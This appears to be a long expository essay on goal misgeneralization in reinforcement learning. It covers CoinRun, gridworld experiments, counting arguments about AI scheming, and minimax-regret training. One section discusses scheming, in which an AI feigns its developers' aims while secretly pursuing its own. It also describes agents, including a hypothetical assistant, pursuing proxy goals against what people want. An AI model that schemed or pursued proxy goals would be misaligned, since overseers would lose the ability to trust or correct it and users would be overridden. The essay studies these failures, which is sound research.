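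Shah and colleagues point out that training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agent earned points for the apples it ate and none for picking up shields, so anyone who read a record of the training episodes could work out that shields have no value of their own.

But the training algorithm does not have to infer this. It adjusts the policy to earn more reward in the situations that come up, and an agent that always prefers shields does well while monsters are around. The training experience contained plenty of evidence about what earned points, but few situations in which always preferring shields would have earned noticeably less. Shah and colleagues did not test a learner that first inferred the scoring rules and then planned with them, but such a learner might have switched to apples on a board without monsters.

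### An agent that cuts down its own forest

The 25-step agents met an unfamiliar board partly because they were good at destroying monsters. Tree Gridworld, another game by Shah and colleagues, makes this effect central. The agent lives on a 10-by-10 board that starts with ten trees, and it earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. If there are fewer than ten trees, a new one appears at a random empty spot with probability

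$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of trees standing, $n_{\max} = 10$, $r_{\max} = 0.3$ and $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$. These settings give the following regrowth rates.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29% | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 24% | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 steps |
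| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

Chopping the last tree earns a point but lengthens the average wait for the next tree from about 12 steps to a million, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce.

This experiment has no separate training and test levels. The agent learns continuously on 256 copies of the board, which are never reset. At first it moves almost at random and rarely chops anything, so the boards usually have all ten trees. At this stage, getting better at chopping earns more reward, whether the agent is learning to chop sustainably or as fast as it can. Then it gets good enough to clear most of the boards, and its reward stays near zero for a long time.

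Shah and colleagues tracked the change by comparing the agent's harvest with those of two other policies. On their measure, which they call affinity, 0 corresponds to moving at random and 1 to always going for the trees. Just before the collapse, the agent's affinity was clearly positive even with only one to three trees standing. Later its affinity at those tree counts fell to near zero, and the trees grew back. By the end, it largely left trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily with seven or more. Shah and colleagues plot one randomly picked run and report the same pattern with other seeds. When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent destroyed all the trees and never recovered.

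It is debatable whether this agent had a wrong goal or only lacked experience. It had never encountered an empty board, so it could not have learned how bad one would be. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent could quickly learn to do the intended task in the new situation, and this agent took a long time to recover. But boards without trees give an agent almost nothing to learn from, so the slow recovery may be weak evidence about its abilities. Shah and colleagues say it could chop at a given speed, which is the skill that sustainable chopping needs. A fairer test would put the agent from just before the collapse on boards with a few trees and measure how quickly it learned to chop sustainably.

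### How much the designers still decided

These games give the agent some evidence of the intended goal, so the sceptic's complaint that the network had none in CoinRun does not fully apply to them. In the keys-and-chests game, an agent that prioritises keys during training loses a little reward through delay. The monster game gives no reward for collecting a shield. In the tree game, the agent receives the correct reward even on empty boards and eventually learns from it.

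The only part of the objection that remains is that the designers decided how weak this evidence would be. Barnett proposed the shortage of keys to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues include both of their gridworlds among their hand-designed examples. In the monster game, changing one setting, so that training used 100 steps instead of 25, removed the problem. The tree game has no planted correlation of the usual kind, but its designers chose a regrowth rule that makes clearing the board disastrous.

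That is a weaker objection than the one against CoinRun, where the goals were tied. If one goal earns slightly more reward than the other, whether an agent learns to prefer it depends partly on how well the training algorithm exploits small differences. The designers also didn't choose how far each agent would go wrong. They chose a 25-step limit and a shortage of keys, but those choices didn't determine that one agent would settle partway between the two goals or that the other would chase the keys in its own inventory.

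### Whether frequent rewards explain the hoarding

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to treat collecting keys as an end, rather than a means of opening chests, partly because keys are "less sparse" than opened chests. More generally, they expect a proxy goal to be easier to learn if it is denser, meaning the agent makes progress on it more often. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who noted that a learner with limited experience or computing power often gets more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy reward.

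The comparison with Singh and colleagues is loose, because nobody paid the agent for keys. Any frequent encouragement had to come from the critic. After each step, the training algorithm computes roughly

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the critic's estimates before and after the step. Suppose the agent finds a key and the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.6. The reward is zero, but $\delta$ is about 0.6, so training makes the moves that led to the key more likely. In the training levels this is sensible, since each key allows the agent to open one more chest. At test the agent has stopped learning, and a habit of going for keys would persist after most of them had become useless.

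This account is plausible, but the reason it gives for preferring keys is weaker than it may seem. Each chest takes one key, so a skilled agent that spends every key in the training levels opens exactly as many chests as it collects keys. Keys have the advantage mainly early in training, when a clumsy agent often picks one up but fails to reach a chest.

Barnett's reasoning suggests that scarcity was the cause instead. Because chests were plentiful, reward depended mostly on finding the next key, so the agent had to learn to seek out keys but could reach chests mostly by chance. That would explain why it hoarded keys even if collecting keys was reinforced no more often than opening chests.

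The two gridworlds offer little support for the density explanation. Apples give immediate reward and shields give none, yet the 25-step agents collected too many shields. In the tree game, fast and sustainable chopping both earn points by felling trees, though fast chopping earns them sooner while trees are plentiful.

None of these studies isolates the effect of density. Langosco and colleagues changed the ratio of keys to chests only between training and test, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how many training levels had many keys. An experimenter could test the effect by training separate groups of agents on mazes where each chest needs one, two or five keys, depending on the group, while keeping walking distances similar and making every key useful in training. If density causes the hoarding, agents that needed more keys per chest should collect more useless keys when all the groups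 are tested in the same mazes.

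## The argument that the designer built in the failure

A sceptic can accept every measurement from CoinRun and the corner maze and still deny that the agents failed at anything. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The training levels reward the intended goal and the proxy goal equally.
2. So the learner has no evidence for either goal.
3. The experimenter calls "intended" the goal that the agent did not learn.
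4. So the failure shows only what the experimenter chose.

The claim of equal reward is correct for CoinRun and the corner maze, but only roughly correct for keys and chests and the monster game, where the agents had some evidence, though it was weak.

### What the learner could have known

Bayes' rule makes the phrase "no evidence" precise. Let $D$ be the record of training, and compare the hypothesis that the game pays for the coin with the hypothesis that it pays for reaching the end:

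$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{end}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{coin})}{P(D\mid \text{end})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}$$

Both hypotheses predict the record equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and training leaves the odds unchanged. A learner that started at 50 to 1 for the end finishes at 50 to 1. Reinforcement learning doesn't compute such odds, but the formula shows that if the rewards didn't decide between the goals, then chance or the learner's own bias did. The sceptic excuses the network because it had no evidence favouring one goal over the other, but that lack of evidence is also why we can learn something about the network from the goal it learned.

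In one case with a planted correlation, the learner did have evidence. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as $x + y - 3$, and the computer asks for the unknown values before it answers. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, so the samples fitted both "ask for the values you lack" and "ask at least one question, then answer". When the researchers tried expressions with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked redundant questions like "What's 6?"

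But the prompt began by describing a computer that could handle "zero or more unknown variables" and would give the answer once it had all the values. These instructions favored the intended rule, even though the samples fit both rules equally well. The model also generalized correctly to one and three unknowns, so it had not picked up "always ask two questions", another rule that fits all ten samples. Shah and colleagues' choice of samples did not determine which of the fitting rules the model would follow.

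We might also fault a learner for failing to notice a tie. Standard training produces a single policy and keeps no record of the alternatives. Shah and colleagues discuss training systems that keep many solutions and ask a person to decide when the solutions disagree. They warn that such a system may be too cautious if it acts only when all its solutions agree. It could also miss the tie in CoinRun, because ten networks that share the same bias will all run past the coin without disagreeing.

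### Swapping the names

If Cobbe and colleagues had written CoinRun to give 10 points for reaching the spot beside the end wall, and had drawn a coin there as decoration, every training image, reward and episode ending would have been the same. With the same random seed, training would have produced a network with identical weights. But if someone then moved the coin and the network still ran to the wall, it would be judged to have succeeded rather than failed.

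| Behaviour after the coin has moved | If the coin is the intended goal | If the end is the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs past the coin to the end | Goal misgeneralization | Success |
| Stops at the coin | Success | Goal misgeneralization |

Goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between what a network does and what somebody wanted, so it is not a property of the network alone. The sceptic is right that this difference did not appear in training.

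CoinRun rewarded agents for reaching the coin years before Langosco and colleagues moved it, and the ordinary Procgen maze rewarded them for reaching the cheese, so the experimenters did not necessarily choose the intended goal to suit the result. The intended goal is more open to dispute in their maze with coloured shapes. The agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. Neither matches the training target exactly, so Langosco and colleagues call this a failure "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

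Redefining the intended goal also explains away only part of the CoinRun agent's failure. If the goal had been "reach the end wall", the agent would pass the test with the displaced coin but fail the test with the permeable wall, because it ran straight through that wall. It would pass both tests only if the designer had intended "move right". Every sequence of moves is optimal under some reward function, so one could keep redefining the goal after each test, but then no agent could ever fail.

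Human conventions about coins don't settle which reading is the proper one. Many people would look at the screen and assume that the coin is the point of the game, but in *Super Mario Bros.*, coins are a bonus, and the player clears a level by reaching its end. A person who had seen only levels with the coin at the end might reasonably consider both goals, and could achieve both by taking the coin on the way.

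A network that starts from random weights and is trained only on CoinRun has no access to these conventions, so they can't make its choice an error of reasoning. They still matter for how people use such systems, because designers rely on them to fill the gaps in what they ask for. A language model has learned from a lot of human writing, so Gopher's question about the value of 6 is harder to excuse than the CoinRun agent's ignoring the coin.

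Calling a goal "intended" is also less arbitrary when somebody has a stake in the outcome. In CoinRun, it is easy to swap one goal for the other partly because nobody has any use for the coins. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to meet at a restaurant instead. Before the pandemic, "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings, just as the coin and the end of the level led to the same moves. But renaming the goal could not make the assistant's later behaviour a success, because Alice has said what she wants.

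### Whether the levels are part of the instructions

Armstrong, whose group repeated the CoinRun experiment, argues that goal misgeneralization and misspecification are variations of one problem, in which the designer has failed to communicate an implicit understanding of the goal. He allows one possible exception, inner alignment, which concerns whether the objective inside a trained system matches the one it was trained on.

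In a post on specification gaming, DeepMind (2020) also defined the designer's task broadly, counting "the choice of training environment" as part of specifying a task in reinforcement learning. On that view, levels that always put the coin at the end specify the task badly, even though the reward function is correct. A sceptic can therefore reasonably argue that the agent followed poor instructions from the designer.

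Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, which helps a designer choose the right fix. A designer who has rewarded the wrong thing can rewrite the reward function, but CoinRun's reward function is already correct, so the designer has to change the levels.

The disagreement is partly about words, since one can call adding new training levels a better specification. But this broad definition is extremely hard to satisfy, because training levels would count as a correct specification only if they ruled out every proxy goal that some later situation could expose. Shah and colleagues call anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety a core difficulty, and note that researchers often fail to do so even in image classification. If hardly anyone can give complete instructions, the failure could be widespread even if the designer is to blame. Blaming the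 designer also doesn't explain why the learner took the incomplete instructions one way rather than the other.

### Four choices and the result they leave open

The sceptic's conclusion, that the failure shows only the experimenter's choice, runs together several choices:

- the correlation, meaning whether the coin and the end coincide in training,
- the name, meaning which of the two the designer intends,
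- the test, meaning which levels pull the two apart,
- visibility, meaning how easily the network can pick up each feature.

The correlation makes the failure possible, the name given to the goal determines which outcome counts as a failure, and the test determines whether anyone sees it. The designer's fourth choice, how visible to make each feature, most directly influences which of the equally rewarded goals the agent learns. If the coin were a single grey pixel, an agent that went to the wall instead would hardly be evidence of a preference for walls. The designer still does not decide the result alone, because how easily a feature can be learned depends on the network as well as the image.

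The actions a goal requires may also affect whether an agent learns it. In the early write-up of the CoinRun and maze experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues described "move right" as a simple proxy in the agent's action space. An agent can follow it by pressing much the same buttons whatever is on the screen. If this explains the result, CoinRun's designers contributed to it by making every level run from left to right. An experimenter could check by using levels that run in either direction, which would remove this shortcut while keeping the coin at the end wall.

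Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test. They stress that these conditions do not guarantee the failure. Because they expect most real tasks to need varied training and to contain proxies, they conclude that whether the failure occurs "depends mostly" on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. When training does not distinguish the proxy from the intended goal and those biases don't match the designer's intention, they call the failure unavoidable.

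When several goals fit the training data equally well, it is close to a truism that bias determines which one the model learns, since "bias" means whatever favours one solution when the data favour none. The claim becomes informative when someone can predict which goal the bias will favour. Langosco and colleagues offer only general expectations, such as that a learned proxy will tend to use simpler features than the intended goal.

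### What agreement between runs shows

If the tie were broken by chance, separate training runs would often end up with different goals. Suppose that each random seed amounted to the toss of a fair coin between "coin" and "end". The probability that ten runs would all learn the same goal is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{2}{1024} \approx 0.2\%$$

The factor of 2 is there because the runs could agree on either goal. If each run instead learns "end" with probability $q$, the probability of complete agreement is $q^{10} + (1-q)^{10}$.

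| Chance that a run learns "end" | Chance that ten runs all agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Ten agreeing runs would be strong evidence against a fair toss, but they would not show that the learner always goes the same way. A learner with a one in five chance of seeking the coin on each run would still go the same way in all ten about a tenth of the time.

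The published results are less detailed than this example. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several seeds without giving the number. Shah and colleagues trained ten CoinRun agents but published only averages. Even so, their invisible-coin test makes an even split between agents that seek the coin and agents that ignore it very unlikely. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin averages 6 points out of 10 and an agent that seeks it averages 9.5. If five of the ten sought the coin, hiding it would lower the group's average from 7.75 to 6. Shah and colleagues found almost no change, although one agent with a mild interest in coins could have had too little effect on the average to detect.

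When ten runs that differ only in their seeds agree, they show a bias of one learner in one environment. The runs share a network design, a training algorithm and a level generator, so they cannot show which of these produced the bias or whether it would persist if any of them changed. Shah and colleagues' replication helps a little, because they changed the algorithm and the network and got the same behaviour in CoinRun.

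Researchers would need a sample of environments to support a general claim, such as that agents prefer places to objects, and CoinRun and the corner maze are only two. If each environment were equally likely to produce agents that prefer the place or agents that prefer the object, the two results would agree half the time. Langosco and colleagues also set up both tests to demonstrate the failure, which further weakens the agreement as evidence.

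No bias could protect a learner against every possible intention. The no-free-lunch theorem states, roughly, that if every way of assigning correct answers to unseen cases is equally likely, no learning algorithm does better than any other. The name swap gives a small version of it. An agent that learns "end" with probability $q$ fails with probability $q$ if the designer wanted the coin, and with probability $1-q$ if the designer wanted the end. Averaged over the two intentions, its chance of failure is

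$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$. A sceptic could say that experimenters will always be able to find a failure by choosing the other intention.

But the average treats every intention as equally likely, when people have some intentions more often than others. A learner whose biases matched what people usually want would fail less often in practice. Shah and colleagues mention the theorem as a possible reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee robustness. They reply that the worst failures would come from a system that knows its behaviour is unwanted and hides this, which would give researchers something specific to look for. The CoinRun results give no sign that the agent knows its behaviour is unwanted.

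### Possibility, direction and frequency

An experiment with a planted correlation can be good evidence that goal misgeneralization is possible, or of the direction of a learner's bias, but poor evidence of how often the failure happens.

One clear case is enough to show that goal misgeneralization is possible, even if the designer arranged that case. CoinRun shows that a capable agent trained with a correct reward function can still pursue an unintended goal. That is true whether or not levels like CoinRun's ever occur outside a laboratory.

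An experiment that tests which of two goals an agent favours needs a planted correlation between them. If some training levels rewarded the coin and not the end of the level, the agent's choice would reflect those rewards as well as its bias. To isolate the bias, the experimenter has to make the two goals coincide during training. The sceptic's objection is then a reason to add controls, such as more seeds, several learners, and levels in which the competing features are equally easy to see.

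The sceptic is largely right about frequency. Shah and colleagues grant that their hand-designed examples give little indication of how often goal misgeneralization occurs. The published cases were also selected. One of the team later explained that they had adjusted the monster game quite a bit before it gave clean results, and had tried many other ideas that never worked well enough to publish.

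We can see what is missing by splitting the chance of failure into parts. Let $T$ mean that training leaves some proxy tied with the intended goal, $W$ that the learner acquires the proxy, and $S$ that a situation separating the two comes up in use. For failures of this kind,

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(T)\times P(W\mid T)\times P(S\mid T, W)$$

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the experimenters tied the intended goal to another goal in training, then tested on levels that separated the two. This set the chances of a tie and of a later separation to 1, so their results bear only on the chance that an agent learns the wrong goal when the two are tied. Suppose that chance is 90%, but a particular feature of a real task produces a tie only 10% of the time, and a separating situation follows only 10% of the time. The chance of failure from that feature is then 0.9%.

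Even if each feature is unlikely to cause a failure, the overall risk can be high, because a task can have many features that never change in training. If 50 independent features each had a 0.9% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 36%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Shah and colleagues propose starting with an estimate of what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when someone varies them at test.

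### Counting the goals that fit

Some writers on AI risk try to infer the probability of learning the wrong goal from the number of goals that fit the training data. This is called a counting argument. CoinRun's training rewards, for example, fit "get the coin", "reach the end", "move right", "touch the tall wall" and many stranger goals. Only one of these is intended, so by this reasoning training will probably produce one of the others.

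Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked such reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They targeted an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own, that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any ulterior goal and still behave well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals, so training has "more" schemers to find. Carlsmith told them that he found a looser version more compelling, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because there are many routes to it, unless there is some reason that training would avoid it.

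Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100,000,000 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get every training example right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on new pairs. Judging by their number alone, we would expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on everything else, but real networks generalize to new sums.

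Networks can also represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly elsewhere. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training passed close to such solutions and ended at one that got 98.5% right. Many solutions fitted the training data equally well, and ordinary training reliably found a good one.

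According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake lies in the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there's no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides the outcomes. If the options in CoinRun are "coin" and "end", the chance of the wrong goal is one half. Splitting "end" into "wall" and "right" raises it to two thirds, although neither the game nor the network has changed.

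*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns the probability that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone describes the process that draws the line or, in the case of a learned goal, the training process that produces it.

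Defenders of counting replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or network weights that produce a behaviour, and that simple behaviours have many more of these. Suppose a program has 100 bits. A rule that uses 20 of them leaves 80 free, so $2^{80}$ programs implement it. A rule that uses 30 leaves 70 free, so only $2^{70}$ programs implement it, which is 1,024 times fewer. Counted this way, the simple rule is more likely, and counting no longer leads to the prediction that networks always memorize.

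This reply preserves the counting argument but relies mostly on simplicity. One critic in the discussion compared the original argument to a lottery, where counting the losing tickets is enough because every ticket has the same chance. If some goals are far more probable than others, we can infer little from the number of goals that fit without knowing how probable each one is. The same critic pointed out that putting the coin in random places in a small share of CoinRun's training levels largely fixed the problem, even though astronomically many odd goals would still have fitted those levels.

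A defender answered that the wrong goals outnumber the right ones even after weighting by any reasonable estimate of a network's biases. The critic asked why that would not also rule out deep learning's existing successes. Neither side had measurements of those biases. For CoinRun, one could argue that "move right" takes fewer bits to describe than "find the coin", which would fit the result, but nobody had worked this out before the experiment.

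Another defender limited the argument by excluding CoinRun as evidence about scheming. Many goals are compatible with good behavior in training because a capable schemer could have any goal and still behave well to serve its plan. The CoinRun agent is far too simple to plan in this way, so it could only have learned a goal whose direct pursuit earned reward in the training levels. So neither its failure nor the ease of fixing that failure is good evidence about how likely scheming is.

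Belrose and Pope also question whether a network contains a goal that could be counted. They describe a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against natural selection. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same food where most dots are flies, so selection can't determine which one the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that talk of goals describes patterns of behaviour, and that evolution and training need only produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

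The CoinRun result still stands. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. also identify goals by behaviour, and the behaviour differs visibly once the coin moves. How much that difference matters depends on which situations are likely, so Belrose and Pope's answer again raises the question of how often each occurs.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that counts are some evidence but deserve less weight the further they are from the way a system was actually trained. In the discussion below the essay, its author noted that only a vanishing fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but that it is not that hard to create a selection process that reliably produces them. A commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a small share of almost any space one might count over. The author called this "a counting argument about counting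 arguments" and said it was open to the same objection.

The CoinRun results fit neither a simple counting argument nor the more optimistic part of Belrose and Pope's case. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the training levels, the agent would probably do something incoherent when the coin moved. Instead it ran capably to the right, which suggests a strong bias towards orderly behaviour. But Belrose and Pope also claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalizing "the way humans want". The agent's behaviour was as orderly as they would predict, but it ran past the coin it was meant to collect.

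## How much distinguishing data prevents the failure

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when some training levels distinguish the two goals. In principle, one such level is enough to tell them apart. If the mouse in the corner maze reaches an empty corner and gets no reward, then reaching the corner is not what earns reward. Researchers have varied how many training levels separate the two goals and how far apart the goals are in those levels. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of levels made a large difference. In some mazes, agents still went to the wrong place after training on thousands of levels in which going there earned nothing.

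### Displaced coins and wandering cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels ran past far fewer coins at test, and larger shares reduced the failure further. The researchers also recorded how often the agents died or got stuck, to distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal. They tested no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

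The 2% figure overstates what an agent loses by ignoring the coin, because it picks up many displaced coins by accident. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained collected about 59% of randomly placed coins. An agent with that record would miss a displaced coin in only

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.59) \approx 0.8\%$$

of the training levels. So a loss of less than 1% of the reward was enough for ordinary training to change the agent's behaviour considerably.

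Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. In one version, they placed it at random 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, so it was short of the end in about two thirds of the levels. The trained agents still collected coins anywhere in the test levels, so they had not merely learned to search the last 20% of the level.

The corner maze gave a different result. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size between training runs. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Once the region covers more than a few squares, the cheese is outside the corner in most levels, so an agent that went to the corner and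 stopped would usually earn nothing.

However, widening the region where the cheese is placed can rule out "go to the corner" without ruling out a looser proxy, "go towards the corner, then take any cheese nearby". Levels that keep the cheese near the corner provide no evidence against this looser proxy. A level can distinguish the intended goal from one proxy but not from another, so even a high share of levels that contradict "go to the corner" doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the intended goal.

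The CoinRun agents could have learned a similar rule, such as "go to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin", but they didn't. One possible reason, which neither group tested, is that the picture in CoinRun scrolls with the character, so a coin on the next platform looks much the same early in the level as near its end. In the maze, the whole layout is visible at once, so cheese in a new area is in a part of the picture where it never appeared during training.

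### Three mazes with an adjustable share

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the share of distinguishing levels more systematically, in three grid games. For each game they wrote two level generators, one whose levels barely distinguish the goals or don't distinguish them at all, and one whose levels mostly do. Each training level came from the second generator with probability $\alpha$. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, added runs at 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on levels from the second generator.

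Two of the games are versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests, where the distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests. In the third, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, which lies on a dish except in distinguishing levels. The dish is in a different place in each level, so the mouse can't rely on location. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and the dish are in separate places, and the episode ends without a reward if the mouse reaches the dish first.

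Ordinary training samples new levels, with a fixed share of distinguishing ones, and raises the agent's average return. With this method, agents in the corner maze misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, the same share as in keys and chests. In the dish game, about 1% was enough.

These percentages amount to many levels, because each round of training used 256 new levels and a run of 200 million steps, the length used for the two cheese games, used about 1.56 million levels. The table gives the expected number of distinguishing levels and the outcome of ordinary training.

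| Share $\alpha$ | Per round | In the whole run | Corner maze | Cheese on a dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 | Roughly where the failure ends | Intended goal |
| 1% | 2.6 | 15,600 | Proxy goal | Intended goal |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,560 | Proxy goal | Proxy goal |
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 16 | Proxy goal | Proxy goal |

When 1% of the training levels in the corner maze had the cheese outside the corner, the mouse trained on more than 15,000 such levels and still tended to go to the corner. Walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of these levels, which hardly changes the total. A designer who checked 500 training levels would have found about five exceptions and might well have concluded that training covered the case.

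No single percentage prevents the failure in every game. If Langosco and colleagues used their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% was only 2,000 levels with random coins, although the agents would have played each one many times. The two studies used different games, observations and training settings, and neither isolates what makes one threshold higher.

Longer training helped a little. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in the dish game beyond 200 million steps, agents at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, training for up to 1.5 billion steps brought diminishing returns.

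The threshold in the dish game also depends on how the agent observes the objects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the cheese one grid in the agent's observation and the dish six identical ones, because they wanted a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. The extra grids made the failure considerably more likely. When each object had one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares of distinguishing data. The 1% threshold therefore applies to a version of the game that they had biased towards the proxy. They added no such bias to the corner maze, where the threshold was about ten times as high.

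### What a small loss makes possible

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved a theorem about why rare distinguishing levels may not be enough. Returns here are scaled from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best. Real training stops short of the best policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall in average return allowed when it stops.

Now take a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, and these are a share $\alpha$ of training. Its average return is therefore

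$$V^R(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \ge V^R(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the policy loses at most 0.02 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. More generally, the theorem shows that whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy that counts as good enough in training pursues the proxy optimally in deployment.

The loss can be much larger after deployment. Suppose 90% of the levels are distinguishing there, and the policy falls more than 0.5 short of the best return in each of them. Its average loss is then more than $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, even though it looked nearly perfect in training.

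The proof shows only that the failure is possible. A policy that seeks the cheese also lies within the tolerance, and the proof does not establish which policy training is more likely to produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model inductive bias. A failure can be possible without being the usual result. In CoinRun with 2% random coins, ignoring the coin would have reduced the agent's reward very little, yet training mostly produced agents that went for it.

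A threshold of 10% also doesn't follow from the theorem, because nobody measured $\varepsilon$ for these agents. The longer runs fit the theorem qualitatively, since more training should reduce the tolerance and allow less reliance on the proxy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers goals that are almost tied. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar lemma for exact ties, where two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If training may output any capable agent that does best in those situations, it may output one that pursues the other goal elsewhere. Allowing any such agent is a strong assumption, because a real training algorithm favours some over others.

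### Training on the worst levels

An average can hide a rare disaster, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, based on regret. An agent's regret in a level is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that the agent gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose one mouse always takes the shortest path to the corner, while another goes to the cheese but wastes some time in every level. Suppose also that the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of the training levels, and that the first mouse gets no reward in those levels.

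| Policy | Average training return | Regret in its worst level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes perfectly to the corner | 0.98 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, a little slowly | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The corner-seeking mouse has the higher average return but does far worse on its worst level. Minimax regret training judges the agent by its worst level. A program called the adversary picks the mix of levels on which the current agent has the highest regret, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. If the agent goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary will pick levels that have the cheese elsewhere, even if those levels were rare at first.

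The second theorem guarantees that this works if the optimization is good enough. In these games, the agent sees the whole level, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it loses at most 0.05 after deployment, whereas the proxy-seeking policy above lost more than 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mix must meet the minimax regret standard.

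The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose from, and it assumes that the reward is correct in them. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything. If two levels look identical but require different moves, no policy can do best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. If the adversary concentrates on such levels, the agent may have little incentive to improve on easier ones.

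Choosing training levels by regret also avoids favoring unsolvable ones, which have zero regret because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead chose the corner-maze levels where the agent scored lowest, the adversary filled its collection with mazes whose cheese was walled off. In most runs, about 80% of the levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner levels, and the agents did not become competent even in ordinary levels.

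### Where the practical versions failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that approximate the worst mix of levels, because no existing program finds it exactly. Robust prioritized level replay samples levels from the usual training mix, keeps up to 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting place. It can keep edited levels that give high regret, so a few useful levels can produce more.

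Both methods require the best possible return in a level. In one version, the researchers calculated it exactly with a program that solves the maze, which few real tasks would allow. In the other, they used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

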